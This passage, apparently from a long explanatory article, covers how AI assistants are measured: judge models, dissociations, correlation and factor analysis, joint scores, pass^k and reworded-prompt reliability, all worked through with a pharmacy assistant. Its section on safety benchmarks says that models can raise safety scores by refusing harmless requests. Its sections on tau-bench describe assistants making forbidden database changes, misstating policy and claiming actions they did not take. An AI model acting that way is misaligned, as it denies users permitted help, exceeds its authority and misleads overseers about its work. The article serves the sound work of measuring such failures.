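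Written criteria seem especially useful for safety. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen 3 judges detailed criteria or had them reason before the verdict. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter judge was right 84.2% of the time with neither, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with the criteria. On difficult chat questions, reasoning helped more. Safety judgements often depend on a particular policy, such as when to refuse, which a judge can't work out by reasoning alone.

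When a program checks whether a response follows a rule, good writing can't influence the result, but formatting can. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind IFEval, discusses an email that must end with a sentence about liking the cake. If the model puts the sentence in bold, an exact text match can fail.

Some rules need both a program and a judge model. If a reply must contain ten titles of at most eight words each, a program can count words but may not be able to find the titles. A judge model could find them, and the program could then count the words. Purpura and colleagues divided the work by type of rule, using programs where they could and a judge model for rules about meaning or business and legal requirements.

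When a judge model grades several qualities, scoring each in a separate request can reduce halo. Sunkavalli tested this on essays with six inexpensive judge models. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory, but it supports giving fluency, understanding and compliance to separate graders.

The instructions can also tell each grader what to ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a fluency judge that must not consider whether a reply is relevant, complete or true, so an off-topic reply loses marks only if the text is hard to read. Instructions for a compliance grader could likewise list the rules and tell it to ignore style.

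Testers need to recheck a judge whenever its model changes. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale, so an assistant could appear to get worse only because the tester had updated the judge. Having both versions grade the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect such a change.

Adding more judge models is a weaker safeguard because they often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three recent judge models with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On ratings with several levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people, whether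 they graded criteria one at a time or all together. Using a separate grader for each criterion therefore doesn't remove the need to check the grades against human labels.

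## When differing scores show separate abilities

An assistant may score 95% on fluency and 60% on compliance because it writes well but follows instructions poorly, because the compliance test is harder, or because that test's grader is less accurate. Comparing many models doesn't settle which explanation is right, because strong models tend to do well at almost everything, and noisy grades can make related abilities look unrelated.

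The best evidence that two scores measure separate abilities comes from changing one model, or its input, and finding that only one score changes. By that standard, compliance can change separately from the ability to do a task. Claims that the two are unrelated across models have much weaker support.

### Dissociations after brain damage

The idea of a dissociation comes from neuropsychology, which studies how brain damage affects mental abilities. A patient who does badly on one task and normally on another shows a single dissociation. The classic case is fluent aphasia, which the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described in 1874. People with this condition speak at a normal pace with mostly normal sentence structure, but they use wrong or invented words and have trouble understanding others.

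This alone doesn't prove that speaking and understanding are separate abilities. Understanding might be harder, so that damage to a shared ability would affect it first. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a patient with the opposite pattern. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with great effort, often leaving out small grammatical words, but they usually follow everyday conversation fairly well. The two conditions together form a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

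Suppose scores on tests A and B depend only on one ability, θ, and both rise as θ rises. Someone with a higher θ than another person should then do at least as well on both tests. If one person does better on A and the other on B, and chance can't explain it, they must differ in something besides θ.

Critics accept this but deny that a double dissociation shows separate modules, self-contained parts that each do one job. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that had learned to read words. Damage to one set of connections harmed its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, even though the network used both sets to read both kinds of word.

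### Opposite results in language models

Most gaps between fluency and compliance are single dissociations, meaning that models do well on fluency and poorly on compliance, but not the reverse. Since fluency is clearly the easier test, these gaps may only reflect difficulty. Testers can sometimes rule this out. IFFR, for example, counts failures only on questions that the model can answer under an ordinary instruction. Difficulty also can't explain why Gemma replied in French when its system prompt required English, since it can write English.

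Double dissociations, in which each of two models beats the other on a different test, are easy to find and often weak evidence of separate abilities. In tests by Purpura and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was far better than DeepSeek-R1 8B at arranging text in lists with dashes but worse at avoiding forbidden keywords. The two models must differ in more than one respect, but this is poor evidence that language models have a separate ability for using dashes. Different training is a likelier reason. Chance also produces such pairs. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and some will give opposite results on any two noisy tests.

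A trivial program can supply half of a double dissociation. A program that always replied "Please ask the pharmacist" would comply perfectly with the pharmacy's rule about doses and understand nothing. An assistant that understood customers but broke the rule would show the opposite pattern. Comparing the two would show only that the compliance test doesn't require understanding.

The format of a test can also change whether people or models score higher. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that require working out the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. Some grids contained figures and others contained strings of characters. GPT-5 solved 54% of the text puzzles and about 28% of the image puzzles. People solved 43% of the text puzzles and, in an earlier study, 81% of the image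 puzzles. These figures are rough because only nine people tried the text version and the puzzles differed between formats. But neither format was harder for both people and GPT-5, and the researchers designed both to measure the same abstract reasoning. The opposite results probably reflect how well people and models read each format.

A single setting can raise one score and lower another. If two models are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but one refuses more readily, that model will do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones.

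### Why a low correlation can mislead

Researchers also compare abilities by calculating the correlation, r, between two scores across many models. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the scores have little or no linear relationship. A low correlation can have causes other than the abilities being separate.

If nearly every model gets full marks on a test, the test's scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Mendonça and colleagues encountered this problem with fluency scores.

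A similar problem arises when a tester compares only models of similar strength. Let u be the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all models. If the scores follow a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the selected group is:

r(selected) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 among all models falls to about 0.41 in a group whose scores are spread a third as widely.

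Noise lowers correlations as well. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, so a score with no noise has a reliability of 1. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect in 1904:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose compliance and understanding have a true correlation of 0.6, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.25. The expected correlation between the scores is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.28, a reduction called attenuation. A tester who saw only the 0.28 might wrongly conclude that the abilities were barely related.

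Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that measurement error becomes very small on a long enough test, and that language model benchmarks are usually long. But adding questions doesn't remove errors that a grader makes consistently.

### The Compression-Decay study

These problems affect one of the few studies that directly compare compliance with accuracy. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) introduced the Compression-Decay Comprehension Test, in which models explain a concept such as recursion or photosynthesis in exactly 35 words. The prompts come in five lengths, from about 2 to about 135 words. Three judge models grade each answer from 0 to 10 for keeping to the word limit and for accuracy.

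The correlation between the two grades was 0.193, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.396. The interval includes 0 but also values close to 0.4, so the result doesn't establish Baxi's claim that compliance and accuracy are orthogonal, meaning statistically independent.

The judges also agreed far less on accuracy (kappa = 0.25) than on compliance (kappa = 0.90). Baxi treats this difference as further evidence that the two qualities are distinct. But such unreliable accuracy grades would lower the correlation even if the qualities were closely related.

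The size of this effect is uncertain because kappa is only a rough substitute for reliability here. It compares single judges on grades reduced to pass or fail, whereas the correlation uses the average of three judges, which is more reliable. If one judge has reliability R, the average of k judges has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), provided their errors are independent. Averaging three judges therefore raises a reliability of 0.90 to 0.96 and one of 0.25 to 0.50. The table shows the result under each assumption.

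| Assumed reliabilities | A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as | True correlation implied by 0.193 | True correlation implied by 0.396 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.25 (one judge) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 0.96 and 0.50 (three judges) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Even with the more favourable reliabilities, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.57. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the reliabilities could be lower than these.

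Averaging a model's grades over all concepts and prompt lengths should remove much of the noise. Baxi publishes such averages for nine models, and compliance and accuracy have a correlation of 0.94 across them. o3 had the best average on both measures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst on both. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that compliance and accuracy are independent.

However, neither correlation deserves much weight, because the published data are inconsistent. The table of averages and the results for different prompt lengths each cover nine models, but only o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 appear in both. Nine models and eight concepts make 72 combinations, yet the correlation of 0.193 is reported to cover 81. Average compliance with medium-length prompts is 6.54 out of 10 in one place and about 0.18 out of 1 in another.

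That last discrepancy undermines what could have been the study's best evidence. Baxi reports that compliance was worst with prompts of about 27 words, while accuracy rose steadily with prompt length. If prompt length really affected the two scores so differently, they would dissociate within each model, and the correlation between models would hardly matter.

The study also includes an "RLHF ablation". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce replies that people prefer, and an ablation removes part of a system to find out what it does. Baxi removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" replies, but didn't change any model's training. Compliance improved in 71 of 72 cases, which suggests that asking for detail can interfere with following a word limit. Because the training stayed the same, the result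 doesn't show that RLHF causes models to break such limits.

Even the size of the improvement is doubtful. GPT-5 has a perfect average after the change, but the sample reply has 24 words instead of 35, which would earn 4 or 5 out of 10 on the published grading scale.

### One general factor or several

Larger comparisons suggest that compliance usually improves along with other abilities. These comparisons often use factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor shows how closely its scores follow that factor. With only one factor, the loading is the test's correlation with it, and the loading squared is the share of the test's variation that the factor explains.

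Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models' results on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had a loading of 0.943 on this factor, and IFBench, the test of unfamiliar rules about a reply, had a loading of 0.861. Multiplying these loadings gives a correlation of about 0.81 between the two tests, as predicted from this factor. τ²-Bench, in which an assistant serves simulated customers under a company's policy, had a loading of 0.818. None of the ten benchmarks measures fluency.

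Leading models all have high general capability, so the correlation among them should be much lower than among 156 models of very different strength. Their uneven IFBench scores can therefore be consistent with the higher correlation in the larger group.

A common factor isn't necessarily a common ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it partly reflects model size. Larger models are better at most things, so any two tests will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Across 19 sets of difficult reasoning tasks, the average correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the correlation but not most of it, although parameter count doesn't capture the amount or quality of the training data.

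The number of factors also depends on the method. In a standard analysis by Kearns, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In an alternative analysis that included model size and allowed for floor and ceiling effects in the tests, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Leaving out only model size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so including size did not cause the split.

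Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in 60 models' results on 44 tasks. They used language models to name the factors, including one called "instruction following and generation". Their method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so it can't show that the ability to follow instructions is independent of the others.

### Refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness

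Safety benchmarks fit a single factor less well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight of them, with 5,255 questions in all. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that a model passes a question is:

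P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of passing changes with ability. If a is 2 and b is 1, a model passes 12% of the time with an ability of 0, half the time with an ability of 1 and 88% of the time with an ability of 2. As Federiakin notes, an ordinary average treats all questions as interchangeable. This method accounts for some questions being harder or more informative than others.

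Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

A model generally passes a test of harmful requests by refusing them, so "ability" on these tests includes a readiness to refuse. Scores on two such tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on the hard subset of OR-Bench, where a model passes by answering harmless requests.

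The opposed scores therefore belong to a single factor, which mainly reflects how readily models refuse requests. Adding the scores together loses much of this information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model could raise its overall safety score just by refusing more requests of every kind.

Truthfulness is a better candidate for a separate quality, since its factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness. Noise may have contributed to this low correlation. When the researchers collected answers from the same model more than once, the grades on TruthfulQA, one of the two tests behind this factor, typically changed on 25% of the questions. But these changes should largely average out over about 800 questions, and TruthfulQA scores had a clear negative correlation (−0.56) with one test of refusal, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result.

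The third factor is less certain. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks the researchers graded by matching strings of text. The two sets of scores might be similar partly because string matching produced the same kinds of error on both. Statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors also disagreed, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two factors to be robust.

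### Rising together and coming apart

Two abilities can rise together across models and still come apart within each one. The table shows three invented models, with scores in percent.

| Model | Understanding | Compliance, short conversation | Compliance, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Medium | 60 | 55 | 25 |
| Large | 80 | 75 | 45 |

Understanding and compliance have a correlation of 1 in both short and long conversations. Yet every model's compliance score falls by 30 points when the conversation gets longer, while its understanding score stays the same. Subtracting the same amount from every compliance score doesn't change the correlation, so a correlation can't show this kind of drop.

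In Kariyappa and Suh's test, longer conversations reduced Gemma's compliance with an English-only rule but not its ability to recognise violations. Even if every model behaved this way, stronger models might still be better at both complying and recognising violations.

Human abilities can also be correlated but separable. Spearman found in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor of intelligence. But an injury can impair one ability and spare another, even if the two tend to go together in healthy people. In fluent aphasia, for example, people speak fluently but have trouble understanding language.

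For language models, the nearest equivalent to an injury is a change to one model, such as further training, which can raise compliance without affecting other abilities much. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared the Yi-1.5 models with versions given extra training for conversation. The conversational versions were clearly better at following instructions but barely differed in mathematics, common sense and reasoning.

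The same study used results from 285 models to estimate how strongly four skills depend on model size and the amount of training data. A higher number means a stronger association.

| Skill | Model size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Instruction following depended least on both. Cai and colleagues suggest that models often acquire it through later training. The researchers partly built in the separation of the four skills by choosing one benchmark to define each, including IFEval for instruction following. The comparison of the two Yi-1.5 versions depends less on these choices, since both versions had the same original training.

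Two training experiments described earlier come close to a double dissociation. Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5 Mini's compliance without changing its science score, while Fu and colleagues' training made Qwen2.5-7B better at mathematics but less compliant. A general gain or loss of ability can't explain both results. But the experiments used different models and different tests, and they show only that training can change the scores separately. As with Plaut's network, the same connections inside a model could contribute to both abilities.

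### Leading an index and falling short at work

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude's 167. Maimon and colleagues similarly found two models with nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, 1322 and 1316, but very different strengths.

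Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to gather context and use tools. They judge the results by the standards they expect of human work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

Hong (2026) later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks of this kind. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that led the index.

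One possible reason is that the index leaves out abilities that the work requires. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. The result could also depend on the choice of tasks, since they all come from one organisation. This is at most a single dissociation, because the work may be harder than the benchmarks.

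The work score doesn't separate understanding from compliance either. A model can lose marks on a research plan because it misunderstood the assignment, ignored an instruction or had poor ideas.

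## What this means for measuring an assistant's reliability

A pharmacy deciding whether to put an assistant on its website needs to know how often the assistant's replies are fluent, show understanding and follow instructions all at once. Separate averages for the three don't show this, because the failures may fall on the same replies or on different ones. The pharmacy also needs to know whether the assistant will keep succeeding as a conversation continues or when a customer rephrases a question. In tests of this kind, success rates are often well below the average scores.

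### Joint scores and their bounds

The joint score is the share of replies that pass every measure. Suppose an assistant passes fluency on 99% of replies, understanding on 95% and compliance on 90%. If no reply fails more than one measure, 1% + 5% + 10% = 16% of replies fail, and the joint score is 84%. If the fluency and understanding failures all occur in replies that also fail compliance, the joint score is 90%.

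In general, for m measures with pass rates p₁ to p_m:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ joint score ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, p_m)

If the three kinds of failure were independent, the joint score would be 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%. The range of possible joint scores is narrow in this example only because all three pass rates are high. With pass rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, the joint score could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, so the tester has to count the replies that pass all three tests.

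Some benchmarks already do this. Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested sixteen systems on 555 customer relationship management tasks. To pass a task, a system had to pass every check, which could cover its actions, their order, its response and the records it was supposed to leave alone. Scores ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. The leading systems had similar overall scores but differed sharply in cost and in their reliability in particular business areas.

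### Long conversations

The same problem arises over the turns of a conversation. If an assistant complies in 90% of its turns and the turns are independent, about 12% of 20-turn conversations (0.9²⁰) will have no violations. At 95% per turn the share is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The assistant would have to comply in about 99.5% of its turns to keep 90% of these conversations free of violations.

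However, turns are probably not independent. With 90% compliance per turn, the share of clean conversations could be anything from 0% to 90%. It would be 0% if every conversation contained exactly two violations, and 90% if the assistant broke a rule in every turn of one conversation in ten and never in the others.

Violations may cluster because some conversations are harder than others. If an assistant complied in every turn of half its conversations and in 80% of turns in the other half, its average compliance would still be 90%, but about 51% of its conversations would have no violations. An early mistake can also lead to more, since the assistant's previous replies are part of the text it continues. For example, a reply in French may make another French reply more likely.

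Compliance can also fall as a conversation goes on, as it did for Gemma's English-only rule and McMillan's coding agent. Suppose it falls steadily from 99% in the first turn to 81% in the twentieth. The average is still 90%, and if the turns are otherwise independent, about 12% of conversations are clean, as before. But a tester who looked only at the first three turns would measure 98% compliance and predict that 67% of conversations would be clean. Running conversations of realistic length and counting the clean ones is safer.

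### Repeated runs of one task

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an assistant can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but it suits customer service less well, because a customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt.

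If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four successful runs and 70 ways to choose any four, so the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%. That method overestimates on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises its fourth power more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

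Pass^k also shows how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two assistants attempt each of two tasks eight times. The first succeeds six times on each task, so its pass^4 is 21%. The second succeeds eight times on one task and four times on the other, so its pass^4 is 51%. Both succeed in 75% of runs, but the pharmacy could safely give the second assistant the task it always completes.

### Results from τ-bench and its successors

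In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, following instructions that the assistant can't see. The assistant has a policy document and tools for reading and changing records. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome and checks whether the assistant gave the customer any required information. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run, and its pass^8, the estimated chance of completing the same task in all of eight runs, was about 25%.

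Those results are now out of date. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older tasks. Sierra's newer test, τ-Banking, is harder. The paper *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes its 97 tasks, which require the assistant to search 698 documents about a bank's products and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the card's history require the assistant to cancel it instead.

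Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced a similar test with 507 business tasks and repeated runs. The table shows results from both.

| Model | Test | Single run | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | τ-Banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-Banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox-bench | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Kimi-K3 | Thinkingbox-bench | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |

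Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single run and by 30 points over twenty runs. A buyer who saw only the single-run scores would greatly underestimate the difference.

GPT-5.5's failures on τ-Banking were concentrated in particular tasks. If it had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be only 2%. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the documents they needed, the best one completed only 39.7% of the tasks, so searching the documents was not the only difficulty.

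Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists scores of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. It doesn't give pass^k, so these figures don't show how consistently the models succeed.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether reliability improves with capability. Narayanan (2026) reports in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports moderate gains on structured tasks and barely any on open-ended ones. On τ-Banking, however, pass^4 more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while the single-run score rose by less than half. Two models on one test are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that consistency can improve faster than average performance.

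### Violations in tasks that end successfully

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* explains that τ-Banking measures success by the updates to the database rather than by how polished the conversation sounds. This check catches violations that make the records wrong, such as opening a fraud dispute that the customer didn't ask for, but it misses violations that leave the records correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, giving the example of an assistant that processes a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

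Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how often this happens. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts on six points:

- whether the assistant's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
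- whether it answered the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed on at least one point, depending on the model and the type of task. The table shows the results for the shop. Its last two columns give the bounds on the joint score and its value if failures were independent, both calculated from the published averages for task success and the six points.

| Model | Task completed | Completed with no violation | Bounds from the averages | If independent |
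|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 45–79% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 0–50% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 0–61% | 27% |

Mistral completed more tasks than Kimi but completed fewer without a violation. The averages alone couldn't have established this order because the bounds are too wide. Assuming independence would have estimated the joint score well for Kimi and fairly well for GPT-5, but underestimated Mistral's by more than a third. Requiring four clean runs in a row lowered the scores much further, to 24% for GPT-5, 4% for Kimi and 3% for Mistral.

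These models are now old. In the airline tasks, disallowed actions made up 24 to 35% of the violations, and many of the others were false statements about the policy or the data rather than broken rules. The joint score counts a minor misstatement the same as an unauthorised refund.

People confirmed 89% of a sample of 150 of the judge's findings, and about 94 to 95% of the airline successes it had marked as faulty. But they checked only the violations it reported, so the number it missed is unknown. They also found faults in the benchmark. In a few cases, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the assistant could act, and the program counted this as a success.

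A judge reading transcripts can't replace the database check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 runs of a later version, τ²-bench, in several ways. A judge model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. In 11 runs, the assistant had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of these runs, even when it had the policy, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred.

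That program would miss the unconfirmed return, because the return itself was expected. To catch both kinds of violation, a tester needs to check the records and the conversation.

### Rewording an instruction

Pass^k repeats exactly the same task, but customers phrase the same request in many ways. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested the effect of such differences with IFEval++, an extension of IFEval. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts, a language model wrote nine variants:

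- Three expressed the same request in different words.
- Three added a further instruction that was compatible with the original ones but didn't count towards the score.
- Three changed a detail of the rule or the task, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

A second model checked the variants for mistakes such as contradictory rules. In a trial with 900 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 898.

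The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 cases in which a model satisfies the rules in all ten versions. Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 scored highest on both the original prompts and reliable@10, but its score fell from 95.9% on the first to 78.4% on the second. The smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on reliable@10.

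Some of this drop is inevitable, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance on each version and the results were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. To find out how much the variants themselves mattered, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times on four open models, with random variation in the replies.

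| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten times | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Varying the prompt lowered these models' scores by 12 to 18 points more than repeating it did. Wording alone may not explain most of that drop, since six of the nine variants changed more than the words. GPT-5 passed all four versions in a group 90.4% of the time when the variants only reworded the request, 88.7% when they changed a detail and 86.5% when they added an instruction.

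The system prompt mattered as well. Giving the model an unrelated role lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and telling it to follow instructions carefully didn't help. A developer who edits the system prompt should therefore repeat the tests, even if the rules stay the same. Like IFEval, IFEval++ doesn't grade the content of replies.

### A report on the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy could combine these measures in one short report. Suppose a tester gives the assistant 1,000 questions, some about doses and others about opening hours or head lice, and has people check a sample of the judge model's grades. The results in the table are invented.

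| Part of the report | What the tester calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Pass rate for each quality | Fluency 99%, understanding 95%, compliance 90% |
| Conditional failure rate | Share of replies that broke a rule, among those that understood the question | 70 of 950, or 7.4% |
| Joint score | Share of replies that passed on all three qualities | 87.5% |
| Repeated trials | pass^4, from eight runs of each question | 74% |
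| Reworded trials | Share of questions that the assistant passed in all ten wordings | 66% |
| Whole conversations | Share of 20-turn conversations without a failure | 55% |
| Weighted errors | Total weight of broken rules per 1,000 replies | 24 |

The conditional failure rate applies the reasoning behind IFFR to understanding. Of the 100 replies that broke a rule, 70 showed an understanding of the question, like reply C in the original example, and 30 did not, like reply B. The developer might reduce the first kind of failure by strengthening the system prompt, but reducing the second kind requires improving the assistant's understanding.

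Pharmacists could set the weights for the errors, as air traffic controllers did for Chang and colleagues. Suppose advice about a dose has a weight of 1 and exceeding 60 words has a weight of 0.05. If 20 of the 100 replies gave advice about a dose and 80 were too long, the total is 24. An assistant that gave advice about a dose in 5 replies and exceeded the word limit in 95 would also have 90% compliance, but its total would be about 10. The report should also state the number of serious errors, since the total depends on the weights.

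Finding no serious errors doesn't prove that there are none. An assistant that gave dose advice in 1% of its replies to dose questions would have about a 5% chance of answering 300 of them without making that mistake. The tester should therefore state how many questions of this kind the assistant answered.

Narayanan groups twelve measures of reliability under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The pharmacy's report covers consistency with repeated trials, robustness with reworded ones and safety with weighted errors, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can predict a failure. Asking the assistant how confident it is may not help predict one. Dong and colleagues had two small Qwen models rate their confidence that they could follow a prompt. The ratings were only slightly better than guessing at predicting which prompts the models would follow.

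For simple rules, a program can prevent failures as well as count them. It could check each draft against the 60-word limit and ask for another if it's too long. In the IFEval++ tests, Qwen3-4B overtook the much larger Llama 3.3 70B when a program could choose from three of its replies to each prompt. This doesn't work for rules that a program can't check, such as the one about doses.

### The case for a single number

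A full report requires 80 times as many replies as a single test, because it runs each of ten wordings eight times, and people have to check some of the grades. A profile may also not settle which of two assistants is better, if each leads on a different measure. The pharmacy has to decide whether to use the assistant, and a single score with a threshold makes that decision easier.

A single score can also be estimated from a small sample of questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, studied how well such samples reproduce the results of eight multilingual benchmarks. With a random 10% of the questions, the ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. But the same samples identified, on average, only 41% of each model's three weakest areas. A small test may therefore be enough to choose between models, but not to identify the chosen model's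 weaknesses.

If reliability is reported as a single number, a joint score is better than an average, because an average lets good writing make up for a broken rule. Some current benchmarks prevent this. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, and a test of office software that counts only objectives completed without breaking the safety rules.

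A joint score still counts a 61-word reply the same as dangerous advice, so the pharmacy should set a separate limit for serious errors. It could reject any assistant that gives dose advice in more than 1 in 1,000 replies to dose questions, then choose the remaining assistant with the highest joint score. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant meets that limit, the tester would need to ask about 3,000 dose questions and find no such error.
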